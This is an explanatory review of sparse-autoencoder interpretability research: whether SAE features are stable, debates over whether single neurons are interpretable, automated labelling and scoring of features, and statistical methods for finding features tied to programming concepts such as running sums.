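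That paper also estimates the probability that each feature in a reference SAE reappears in another run, by training several more SAEs with different seeds. Comparing only two runs can't distinguish a feature that appears in nine runs out of ten from one that appears in half of them. For someone studying code, these estimates are most useful for the few features that a search has already selected. A running-sum feature that appears in nearly every run is a better basis for further experiments than one that appears in only one.

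Two features with closely matching directions can still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore compares how ablating each feature in a matched pair changes the output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that had similar effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11, possibly because a small difference at an early layer has more remaining layers in which to grow. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on a language model before assuming the same is true of code features.

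### Changing the width

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete, and atomic (its members cannot be split into smaller parts). They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and also used two Gemma Scope SAEs.

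Leask and colleagues tested whether a smaller SAE's features were complete by adding features from a larger one. If the reconstruction error falls, the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the combined SAE represents the same thing twice, and removing the similar old features corrects this. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the larger SAE's features by comparing their decoder directions with those in the smaller SAE. In GPT-2, they counted a feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

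Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. Small SAEs therefore miss some information altogether, rather than just describing it more coarsely.

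To test whether features can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their larger SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split an "Albert Einstein" feature into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the correct original feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

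The parts also resembled features that smaller SAEs learn directly from activations, which suggests that large dictionaries contain many combinations of simpler features. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. It was also trained to use few features at a time, so its parts may be artefacts too. The parts of "Android operating system" included mobile phones and operating systems, but also Californian cities. The experiments are strong evidence that these SAEs did not find indivisible units, but they don't show what the indivisible units would be, or whether any exist. Leask and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

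### A loop feature that misses some loops

Feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a narrower one covers, can create gaps that the language model doesn't have. Suppose a model marks every loop with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the loop is `while True`. An ordinary `for` loop gives the activation (1, 0), and `while True` gives (1, 1). Two different dictionaries can reconstruct both activations exactly. One has features for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and needs both for `while True`. The other has features for (1, 0) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and needs only one for each loop, so its (1, 0) feature doesn't respond to `while True`.

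Training rewards sparsity, so it favours a single feature along the diagonal, which combines the loop direction with the direction specific to `while True`. The "loop" feature is then inactive at `while True`, even though the loop direction is present in the model's activations there. Costa and Tolooshams cite a theoretical analysis that derives splitting and absorption from the conditions an optimal L1 dictionary must meet. According to that analysis, absorption follows from the training objective, so longer training alone would not remove it.

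If one loop in ten is `while True`, the loop feature gives no false alarms but misses 10 percent of loops. It could also mislead a causal experiment, because ablating it does nothing at `while True`, where its strength is already zero. Unchanged output there is not evidence that the model ignores loops. Ablating the diagonal feature removes two concepts at once. A simple check is to take the dot product of the activation with the loop feature's decoder direction. At `while True` the result is 1, which shows that the loop concept is present, although with real activations an overlapping direction could produce a similar result.

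### SAEs on untrained models

A feature that belongs to the model should reflect something the model learned. As a control, researchers have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. Common summary scores, including automated ratings of how interpretable the features are, were broadly similar for random and trained transformers. Some features of trained models clearly came from learned computation, but the average scores often did not show whether an SAE had found any such features.

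Random networks can produce interpretable features because their input already has structure. Every `+=` token enters the model as the same vector, and the residual stream carries that vector forward while random layers add to it. An SAE could therefore learn an interpretable `+=` feature from a model that can't write Python. Random attention also mixes in some information about earlier tokens, so a feature that depends on nearby text could also come from a random network.

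A running maximum is harder to explain in this way, because recognising one requires relating a comparison to an assignment on another line, regardless of the variable's name. A researcher can run the same search for a running-maximum feature on the trained model and on a randomised copy. If both searches find equally good features, she can learn about Python source code from their activation patterns, but nothing about what the model learned.

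### Consistent features and useful ones

Defenders of SAEs reply that training choices can make features more consistent and that a dictionary doesn't have to be unique to be useful.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) studies whether penalizing the SAE's weights makes features more stable. It reports three measures of agreement between seeds: the average similarity of each feature to its closest counterpart, the fraction of features with a counterpart above 0.7, and a stricter fraction for which the encoder and decoder directions must both exceed 0.7 and match the same counterpart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pools the features from several runs, removes near-duplicates, and starts new SAEs from the pool. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that a narrower dictionary should also help, but Leask and colleagues' experiments show that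 it misses more information.

Agreement between seeds still does not prove that a feature belongs to the model. In the loop example, the training loss favors the diagonal in every run, so ten SAEs could all learn a "loop" feature that misses `while True`. SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights might also learn consistent features. High agreement rules out the SAE's starting weights as the source of a feature, but not the training loss or the text.

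Leask and colleagues make the second reply themselves, recommending that researchers try several widths and choose whichever best suits the task. This is reasonable for many experiments on code. If steering with a feature reliably makes a model write accumulators, and steering with a random direction doesn't, the result stands even if another SAE would have split that feature in two. But the instability does mean that researchers can't count a model's concepts by counting features.

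### The case for single neurons

Neurons don't have these problems with seeds and widths, because they are part of the language model and are the same for every researcher who studies it. Researchers turned to SAEs because so many neurons seemed polysemantic, and according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the current consensus is still that interpreting a model requires moving beyond the single neuron.

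On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that consensus in an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He had helped to establish the consensus by co-writing a 2020 paper on InceptionV1, an image-recognition model. The paper made one of the model's neurons a standard example of polysemanticity because the neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

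People had looked before for a property that cats and cars share. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a neuron that detected sleekness, for example, should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but that neurons like this one responded only to cats and cars. Cammarata now argues that this neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In a revision of 30 October, described in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

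Cammarata calls the general process *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron first responds to one pattern and then to related ones, so that a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron, in a large language model, responded to "pr" and also to strings in Base64, an encoding that turns data into plain characters. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr".

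With the help of current AI tools, he examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 percent had one main meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he examined *neuron poles*, which are the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activations. He estimated that about 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

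Press reports have compared these numbers with the 1.7 percent from a project he led at OpenAI in 2023, but the three figures measure different things. In that project, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, and a score measured how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations.

| Audit | Model | Units | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | An automatic explanation that predicted activations well | 1.7% |
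| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026, preliminary | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with related offshoots | About 90% |

The two GPT-2 XL figures are the closest to a fair comparison because they come from the same model. Sampling error is small, about 4 percentage points either way for 500 neurons. But the tools improved between 2023 and 2026 and the standard for success changed, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent can't be credited solely to a discovery about neurons.

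Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the new standard. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found the work interesting but thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

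Much depends on the definition. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball supports Cammarata by imagining a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. But the example also shows that an inventive reader can find a common thread in almost any list. A proposed meaning deserves belief only if it predicts how the neuron responds to new inputs, including ones where it should stay inactive. Cammarata's V shape has some support of this kind. It is unclear whether the Qwen3-32B neurons had to pass a comparable test. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper that could settle the question.

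There is independent evidence that neurons can specialise. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained MLPs on artificial data made up of clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the answer. Many neurons came to respond mainly to one cluster, although the networks received no cluster labels. Ordinary training can therefore produce monosemantic neurons when the data have such groups, but real text may not divide so neatly. However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) trained SAEs on the image model that Cammarata reinterpreted, and found curve detectors that were not visible in single neurons. Even if most of that model's neurons have a clear meaning, examining them one at a time misses some of what the model detects.

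### What readable neurons would mean for SAEs

If Cammarata is right about MLP neurons, SAEs trained inside the MLP lose much of their purpose, because researchers could study the neurons directly, without reconstruction error or the need to choose a width. Arora, Wu and colleagues had earlier found that neurons are about as sparse a set of units as SAE features, which also supports studying the neurons directly.

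Directions would overlap in the residual stream even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, which fits the title of the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each adds its own direction to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. A researcher who has only the activation after layer 20 would still need some method to separate these directions.

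In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects the residual stream to need a method that finds small subspaces. In Goodfire's work on vision models, the representation of a rabbit occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. If concepts in code have the same form, an SAE that assigns one direction to each feature would split "loop" into several features, and SAEs trained with different seeds could split it differently.

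Being able to read neurons would also not establish how they affect the model's output. Nanda worries that knowing part of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture, since its effect can depend on which other neurons are active. Even if a neuron responded to accumulators under any variable name, researchers would still need to change its activation to test its effect.

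## Naming a feature from what activates it

The features of a newly trained SAE have numbers but no names. To name a feature, researchers usually collect passages that activate it and look for what the passages have in common. Because an SAE can have a million features, researchers now use language models for most of this work and other language models to check the results.

### From passages to a label

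Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used version of this process in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of general text through the language model and its SAE, and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then gave 40 passages of 32 tokens to an explainer, a language model that writes a short description of the feature. The prompt marked the activating tokens and listed how strongly the feature activated on each. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

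The passages that activate a feature for running sums might include `total += v`, `acc = acc + x` and `size += len(row)`. An explainer could reasonably propose the name "adds to a running total".

The simplest choice is to show the explainer only the passages that activate the feature most strongly, called maximum-activating examples. These are also the easiest to interpret. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that its evaluators could tell a feature's strongest examples from inactive passages more easily than they could its weaker examples. However, Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples, though concise and specific, often didn't fit the passages that activated the feature less strongly. Sampling passages from all levels of strength produced labels that covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

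In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT-5-mini label each of 36,864 features in SmolLM2, a small open model, from the 16 contexts that activated it most strongly. One label describes component names and arrow functions in React, a JavaScript library. Another describes type declarations in C and C++ graphics code. A third covers file extensions and command-line keywords such as `yml` and `compile`, but also the "M" in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". This third label reads more like a list of the examples than a concept, so either the feature is polysemantic or GPT-5-mini missed the pattern.

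The prompt can also influence the label. Marcílio-Jr and Eler marked the activating tokens with double angle brackets, and one label describes tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The explainer probably treated the highlighting as part of the text.

Some features activate too rarely to provide enough examples for naming. In a Gemma 2 9B dictionary of 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that about 30 percent were active no more than 200 times in their sample, and 15 percent were never active. With text closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 15 and 1 percent. A feature for an uncommon programming library could therefore go unnamed because the sample contains no code that uses the library. The short passages also limit this method for code, because a variable's starting value can be more than 32 tokens before the line that updates it.

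### Asking a judge to predict activity

To score a label, researchers give it to a second language model, the judge, and test whether the judge can predict where the feature is active. In *detection*, the judge predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In *fuzzing*, researchers mark some tokens in a passage, and the judge classifies them as fitting the label or not. In *simulation*, the judge predicts the feature's activation strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.

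For detection and fuzzing, one common summary is balanced accuracy:

*balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples accepted + share of inactive examples rejected)*

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) tests a feature's label on 50 examples that activate the feature, spread evenly over ten levels of strength, and 50 that don't. Guessing which examples activate it would score 0.5. Suppose a researcher tests the label "code errors" this way. The feature is most active on misspelt variable names and divisions by zero, but it is also weakly active on correct `try` blocks and on comments such as `# TODO: clean up`.

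| Passages | Number | Judge predicts "active" |
|---|---|---|
| Active, strongest fifth | 10 | 10 |
| Active, next two fifths | 20 | 8 |
| Active, weakest two fifths | 20 | 3 |
| Inactive | 50 | 3 |

The judge accepts 21 of the 50 active passages (0.42) and rejects 47 of the 50 inactive ones (0.94), so the balanced accuracy is 0.68. It would have been 0.97 if the researcher had tested only the strongest fifth of the active passages. "Code errors" therefore describes the feature's strongest activations much better than its full range. This difference matters for any label of that kind, including the one Anthropic gave to a code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

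The score also depends on the inactive passages. Suppose the researcher replaces the label with "code", and the judge accepts all 50 active passages. If the inactive passages come from random web pages and only three contain code, the label scores 0.97. If the inactive passages are all programs, the judge accepts them too and the score falls to 0.5. A fair test of a code feature therefore needs inactive passages that are also code, preferably close to what the label describes.

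Even a good score can hide many false alarms, because most features are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues report that a typical feature is active in less than 0.01 percent of contexts. At 0.01 percent, 100 passages in a million would activate the feature. With the accuracy in the table, the judge would find 42 of them, but it would also flag about 60,000 passages where the feature is inactive.

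Detection and fuzzing can expose different mistakes. Suppose a feature responds only to closing brackets that end a function call, but its label is "closing brackets". The label scores well in fuzzing because the marks on active examples fall on closing brackets. It scores badly in detection because nearly every program contains a closing bracket, so the judge accepts them all. *DECODE* (2026) uses three explainers and three scores for each feature, so that a label doesn't depend on a single model's judgement.

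A more basic problem with some published scores is that the test can be passed without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 random GPT-2 Small features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Most active examples were 17-token passages in which the middle token activated the feature most strongly. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

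The stored tests don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code. When he instead assumed random marks on the inactive examples, the rule scored 0.880, not clearly better than the judges' scores. He also found little sign that the judges had used the shortcut, although only 16 examples per judge could reveal it. Still, a score of 0.84 doesn't prove that the label helped.

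Chen addresses this by repeating the test with shuffled labels. On passages cut at random positions, one judge's simulation score was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so that judge was clearly using the labels, even though the correlation was modest.

### Reading names from the weights

The decoder direction offers a second source of names. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation and a vector for that token, called its unembedding. Taking the same dot product with a feature's decoder direction shows which tokens the feature promotes directly. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, combined this with a similar reading of the encoder:

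*input score of a token = encoder row · the token's embedding*

*output score of a token = normalised decoder direction · the token's unembedding*

A token's embedding is the vector that represents it at the model's input. Computing both scores requires only the weights, so there is no need to run text through the model or use another model to write a description.

The text that activates a feature and the tokens it promotes can suggest different names, because a feature is often active on one thing and promotes what comes next. At `if v >`, a feature might be active on `>` and promote ` best` and ` 0`. It could be named "greater-than sign" for its input or "value to compare with" for its output. A feature active inside an unfinished call such as `print(total` might promote `)`, and one active on the file path `/usr/` might promote `bin` and `local`. In each case, both the input-based name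 and the output-based name would be correct.

Some features are simple to name only from their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no obvious pattern. They point out that describing what activates a feature in a late layer may mean approximating everything the model has computed up to that layer.

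Liu and Deng measured how often features have a recognisable set of tokens. They required each feature's ten highest-scoring tokens to have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores to be concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B passed by the output reading, averaged over layers. The share was high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. The input reading gave much the same pattern, as expected, because Gemma uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding.

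The two readings differed in Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output vectors for tokens. By the input reading, many features passed in the first layers, but almost none did after the first third of the model. By the output reading, almost none passed at the start, and over half did in the final layer. Early features in this model mostly detect tokens and late ones mostly predict them, so an output-based name is unlikely to be informative for an early feature.

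These shares depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, though the pattern across layers was fairly stable when they varied those thresholds. The spelling requirement also fits many programming concepts poorly. It suits a feature that promotes `http`, `HTTP` and `https`, but one that promotes `total`, `acc` and `sum` would probably fail, even though its meaning is clear.

To check the output reading, Liu and Deng ablated features that had passed and measured the change in the score of the token each promoted most. They compared each with a failed feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Ablating the feature that had passed caused the larger change in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. This is causal evidence, but they tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most strongly, so weaker activations could have less effect.

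Some features may have no useful name based on tokens. Liu and Deng found features that mainly affect which positions the next attention layer attends to. In code, such a feature could mark an opening bracket so that later positions can attend to it. Its input-based name might be "opening bracket", which is correct but omits what the feature does, and its output tokens might look random.

### Training a model to write the labels

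Two projects from 2026 train language models to describe a feature directly from its decoder direction. Both add the direction to the model's activations while it reads a prompt asking for a description.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, first trained a language model, the explainer, on existing Neuronpedia labels. The explainer then wrote six candidate labels for each of several thousand new features. Another language model wrote four texts from each candidate, and the researchers measured how strongly these texts activated the feature. They trained the explainer to prefer the label whose texts activated the feature most over one whose texts activated it less, and repeated the process once.

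They evaluated the labels in three ways. *Generative accuracy* is the share of ten new texts, written from the label, that activate the feature at more than half its recorded maximum. The *input score* is the share of labels for which texts meant to activate the feature do so more strongly, on average, than neutral texts. For the *output score*, a judge sees three sets of text, one generated while steering with the feature and two while steering with random features, and picks the set that matches the label. Guessing would give 33 percent. The table shows the results for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

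| Labels | Generative accuracy | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default, by GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 49.0 | 69.3 |
| Neuronpedia, by GPT-5 | 54.5 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4 | 68.0 | 76.0 |

Much of the gain over the default labels also comes from using a better explainer. In a significance test, SAEExplainer's generative accuracy was 5.9 points higher than GPT-5's, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.2 to 9.7, though the test used a slightly lower accuracy for GPT-5 than the table shows. SAEExplainer's 6-point lead in output score was not quite significant. Across the three models and two layers per model that He and colleagues tested, its generative accuracy ranged from 27 to 58 percent, so a large share of the texts written from its labels still failed.

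SAEExplainer gave some code features more specific labels than Neuronpedia did. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia's label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written from this label didn't activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and parts of its Flutter library, and a text written from it produced an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6. For a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia's label was "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer's label was code that sets up and fills databases, especially in Laravel, a PHP framework.

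Broad labels also make features hard to tell apart. He et al. took the 10 percent of feature pairs with the least similar decoder directions and measured what share also ranked in the top 10 percent for label similarity. The share was 15.9 percent for the default labels and 3.7 percent for SAEExplainer's, compared with the 10 percent expected if labels were unrelated to directions. Features with dissimilar directions don't always represent different concepts, since the angle between them depends partly on the SAE's design, but the difference between the two sets of labels is large.

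However, rewarding a label for the highest activation it can produce may bring back the bias of maximum-activating examples. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to ten, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell. They suggest that choosing the highest activation favours narrower labels. In Gemma 2 9B, output scores were lowest in the deepest layer they tested, although input scores there stayed above 80 percent. Liu and Deng's output reading works comparatively well in late layers, so the two methods could complement each other.

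*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 models on up to 48,000 pairs of decoder directions and Neuronpedia labels, using only labels that fitted the examples well. A judge compared the new labels with the existing ones for features left out of the training. For layer 16 of the 27B model, the labels matched for 52 percent of features sampled from the whole dictionary, compared with 1.6 percent before training. Agreement reached 80.5 percent for features near the start of the dictionary, which Matryoshka training tends to keep general. In the 1B model, agreement never exceeded 36 percent, and in all three model sizes it was lowest in the latest layer tested.

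Meng and colleagues stress that a label can match the reference and still be wrong. The reference labels describe strongly activating text, so a model that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. The test features had also all passed a quality filter, so the results may not hold for features that are hard to describe. In a few cases, the trained model may have done better than the reference. For example, one feature consistently activated most strongly on the word "forever". Neuronpedia labeled it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model labeled it "forever".

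### Syntax or meaning

The text that activated the Dart feature so strongly contained `flutter`, `dart:core`, `Zone`, `async` and `Future`. The feature might represent the Dart language, or it might only respond to some of these strings. Critics of SAEs often raise this doubt about features named after concepts. For example, *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, an informal blog post that used only 70 texts and GPT-2 Small, looked for a Python feature and found one that was active on `):` and keywords such as `for` and `if`, but also on parentheses in mathematics.

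In *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a judge sees ten strong activations of a feature. The feature counts as conceptual only if one meaning fits at least six of them and no rule about surface form is enough to explain the pattern. Surface form includes punctuation, local syntax and the spelling of programming functions, so a feature for keywords, brackets or the name of a PHP function would fail.

A code feature that fails this test can still be useful to the model. In Python, `):` often comes just before an indented block, and a model that tracks it can predict the line break and indentation that follow. Naming this feature "Python" or "defining a function" would be a mistake, because "`):`" describes it better.

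*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested the objection more directly, using features that seemed to represent reasoning. It inserted the tokens that activated these features most into unrelated text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 percent of the features became significantly more active, though for some the effect was weak. Many of these features are therefore sensitive to particular words, but they may still respond to meaning, because inserting words that people use when reasoning also changes what the text means.

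*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) compares how strongly a feature activates on the original text, a paraphrase, the same tokens in random order, and an unrelated text. A feature that responds to meaning should stay strongly active on the paraphrase and weaken on the shuffled tokens.

Code allows a stricter version, because researchers can edit a program and run its tests to check that its behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a feature is active on PHP's `password_hash($pw, PASSWORD_DEFAULT)`, which turns a password into a form that's safe to store. The following checks would help determine whether "password hashing" is the right name.

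| Check | Text to try | Expected if the name is right | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another programming language | `bcrypt.hashpw(pw, salt)` in Python | Active | Both versions contain `hash` and `pw` |
| Renamed identifiers | `from bcrypt import hashpw as f`, then `f(a, b)` | Active at `f(a, b)` | Attention may carry `hashpw` to every later line |
| Description in prose | "Store a salted one-way digest of the secret typed at login" | Active | The feature may respond to security in general |
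| A look-alike | `hash_file('sha256', $path)`, which computes a file's checksum | Inactive | A feature for the exact string `password_hash` would also be inactive |

The checks are more informative together. A feature for the string `password_hash` would pass the last check but fail the others, and a feature for security in general could pass the third but fail the last. Researchers should also compare activation strengths. If the activation falls from 40 on the PHP version to 2 on the Python version, the feature is still active but mostly responds to something specific to PHP.

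A feature that fails the Python check may still be part of how the model represents password hashing. The SAE could have split the concept into one feature for each programming language, so a researcher should look for other features that are active on the Python version. Failing the prose check is less serious, because a feature could represent password hashing only in code. More accurate names would then be "password hashing in PHP" for a feature that fails the Python check and "password hashing in code" for one that fails only the prose check.

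## Finding the features that track a programming concept

A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents running sums has to look for a feature that tracks them. She could search the feature labels for "running sum", but many labels are too broad or describe only a feature's strongest activations. She could instead collect programs that contain running sums and programs that don't, run the model on both sets, and rank every feature by how well it separates them.

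### Strength and frequency

A feature can separate two sets of inputs by activating more strongly on one set or by activating on it more often. Tahimic and Cheng (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) scored these two differences separately when they looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that distinguish programming problems the model solves from problems it fails. They adapted their method from work by Javier Ferrando and colleagues on how models recognise entities.

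The *t-statistic* compares strengths:

*t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₀²/N₀)*

Here *m₁* and *s₁* are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's strength on programs with the concept, *m₀* and *s₀* are the same for programs without it, and *N₁* and *N₀* are the numbers of programs. The denominator estimates how much the difference between the means would vary by chance. Tahimic and Cheng calculate the means and standard deviations using only programs where the feature is active.

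The *separation score* ignores strength:

*separation = share of programs with the concept on which the feature is active − share of programs without it on which the feature is active*

Suppose there are 100 programs with a running sum and 100 without, and all the standard deviations are 2.

| Feature | Programs on which it is active (with, without) | Mean strength when active (with, without) | t | Separation |
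|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100 | 6, 4 | 7.1 | 0 |
| B | 60, 10 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Feature A has the higher t-statistic, and feature B has the higher separation score. A could be a general arithmetic feature that is stronger when the arithmetic happens in a loop. B is closer to being on for one kind of program and off for the other. Tahimic and Cheng use the t-statistic to choose features for prediction and the separation score to choose features for steering. They reason that steering with a feature active mostly on one kind of program can change that kind without disturbing the other.

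The two scores differ this much only because the t-statistic leaves out programs on which the feature is inactive. If those programs counted as strength 0, B's means would be 3 and 0.5 and its t-statistic would be 7.5, so the t-statistic alone would be enough to find both features.

Leaving them out also creates a problem with rare features. Tahimic and Cheng define *N₁* and *N₀* as the total numbers of programs, including those on which the feature is inactive. If a feature is active on only four programs in each set, with mean strengths of 7 and 4, their formula gives it a t-statistic of 10.6, which is higher than A's but based on only eight programs. Counting only the programs on which the feature is active gives 2.1. Researchers can avoid the problem by using that count or by requiring a feature to be active on a minimum number of programs.

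### Which token to read

Both scores need one strength per program, but a program has many tokens. Tahimic and Cheng use the strength at the last token of the prompt, because earlier research suggests that tokens at the end of an instruction carry information about the whole instruction. The model hasn't written any code at that point, so a feature that separates solved from unsolved problems can't be responding to a mistake in the program. It might respond to the problem's difficulty or to a topic the model handles badly.

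One can look for a concept in existing code at the token itself, such as `total` in `total += v`, but Vasson and colleagues' probes did much better at the end of the statement. The line break is another candidate. *Beyond Sequences* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a code model that uses the line break's vector to determine how the next line depends on earlier ones, citing previous findings that this token gathers context. Other models may store a variable's role elsewhere, so several positions are worth trying.

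Researchers can also average a feature's strength over all tokens. This works well for properties of a whole text, such as its tone, but it can miss a concept that appears in only one place. A feature with strength 10 on one token in 200 and zero on the rest has an average of 0.05, so it would rank below a feature with strength 0.1 on every token.

### Filters and minimal pairs

Some features score well because they respond to something common that happens to differ between the sets. Tahimic and Cheng removed features active on more than 2 percent of a sample of general text. This removes many features for punctuation and common words but may leave general features for code. If only 1 percent of the sample is code, a feature active on all code and nothing else still passes. A study of running sums should therefore apply a similar filter using ordinary programs.

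The two sets can also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. Programs with running sums tend to contain more loops and numbers than programs without them, so features for loops and numbers would rank highly. Researchers can reduce this problem by using minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the property under study.

Linguists have long used such pairs, and SAE researchers now use them too. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) searches for features with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence breaks a grammatical rule and the other obeys it. The pairs cover 13 linguistic phenomena, and the study sets aside 20 percent of the pairs for testing. For *LinguaLens* (2025), Jing, Yao and colleagues built a large set of counterfactual sentences in English and Chinese, on topics ranging from word formation to how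 context affects meaning.

In code, the counterfactual edit from `total += v` to `total = v` produces a pair of programs that differ only in that statement. Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a feature's strength has a standard deviation of 4 across programs, and the edit lowers it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 in the differences. With 50 pairs, the unpaired t-statistic is 1.25, which is unremarkable. The paired t-statistic, which divides the average difference by its own standard error, is 7.1.

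This edit also removes the `+=`, so a feature for the operator would separate the pairs perfectly. Changing `total = total + v` to `total = other + v` removes the running sum but keeps both operators. A feature whose activation drops after both edits is a better candidate, although it could still be responding to a repeated variable name. Vasson and colleagues' study, covered in a later section, centers on edits that change a variable's role.

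### The best of 426,000 features

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a search over 16,384 features at each layer covers about 426,000 features. Even if none of them were related to the concept, some would separate the two sets by chance. For an unrelated feature, the t-statistic behaves roughly like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the largest of 426,000 independent draws is typically about 4.6. A top t-statistic of 4.6 is therefore expected by chance in this search, even though the same value would be overwhelming evidence for a feature chosen in advance.

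Tahimic and Cheng's highest t-statistics were 5.09 for solved problems and 5.68 for unsolved ones. If the draws were normal and independent, about 7 percent of searches would produce a score of at least 5.09 by chance, and about 0.3 percent would produce at least 5.68. The second score is therefore much harder to dismiss as chance. These percentages are rough. The filter and the many features that are never active at the last prompt token leave fewer candidates, so high scores are less likely to occur by chance. But features that are active on only a few programs produce extreme scores more often than a normal distribution would.

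The highest separation scores, 0.221 and 0.201, are also close to what chance could produce. The search used half of about 1,000 problems, and the model solves about 30 percent of them, so it compared roughly 150 solved problems with 350 unsolved ones. For a feature active on half of all problems, the standard error of the separation score is about 0.05, so 0.221 is about 4.5 standard errors. The same score would be stronger evidence if the feature were active less often.

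Researchers can measure the role of chance by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search. The best score from each shuffled search shows what chance produces with the same features and programs, including any overlap between features. Trying several tokens or scoring methods enlarges the search, so each shuffled search should try them too.

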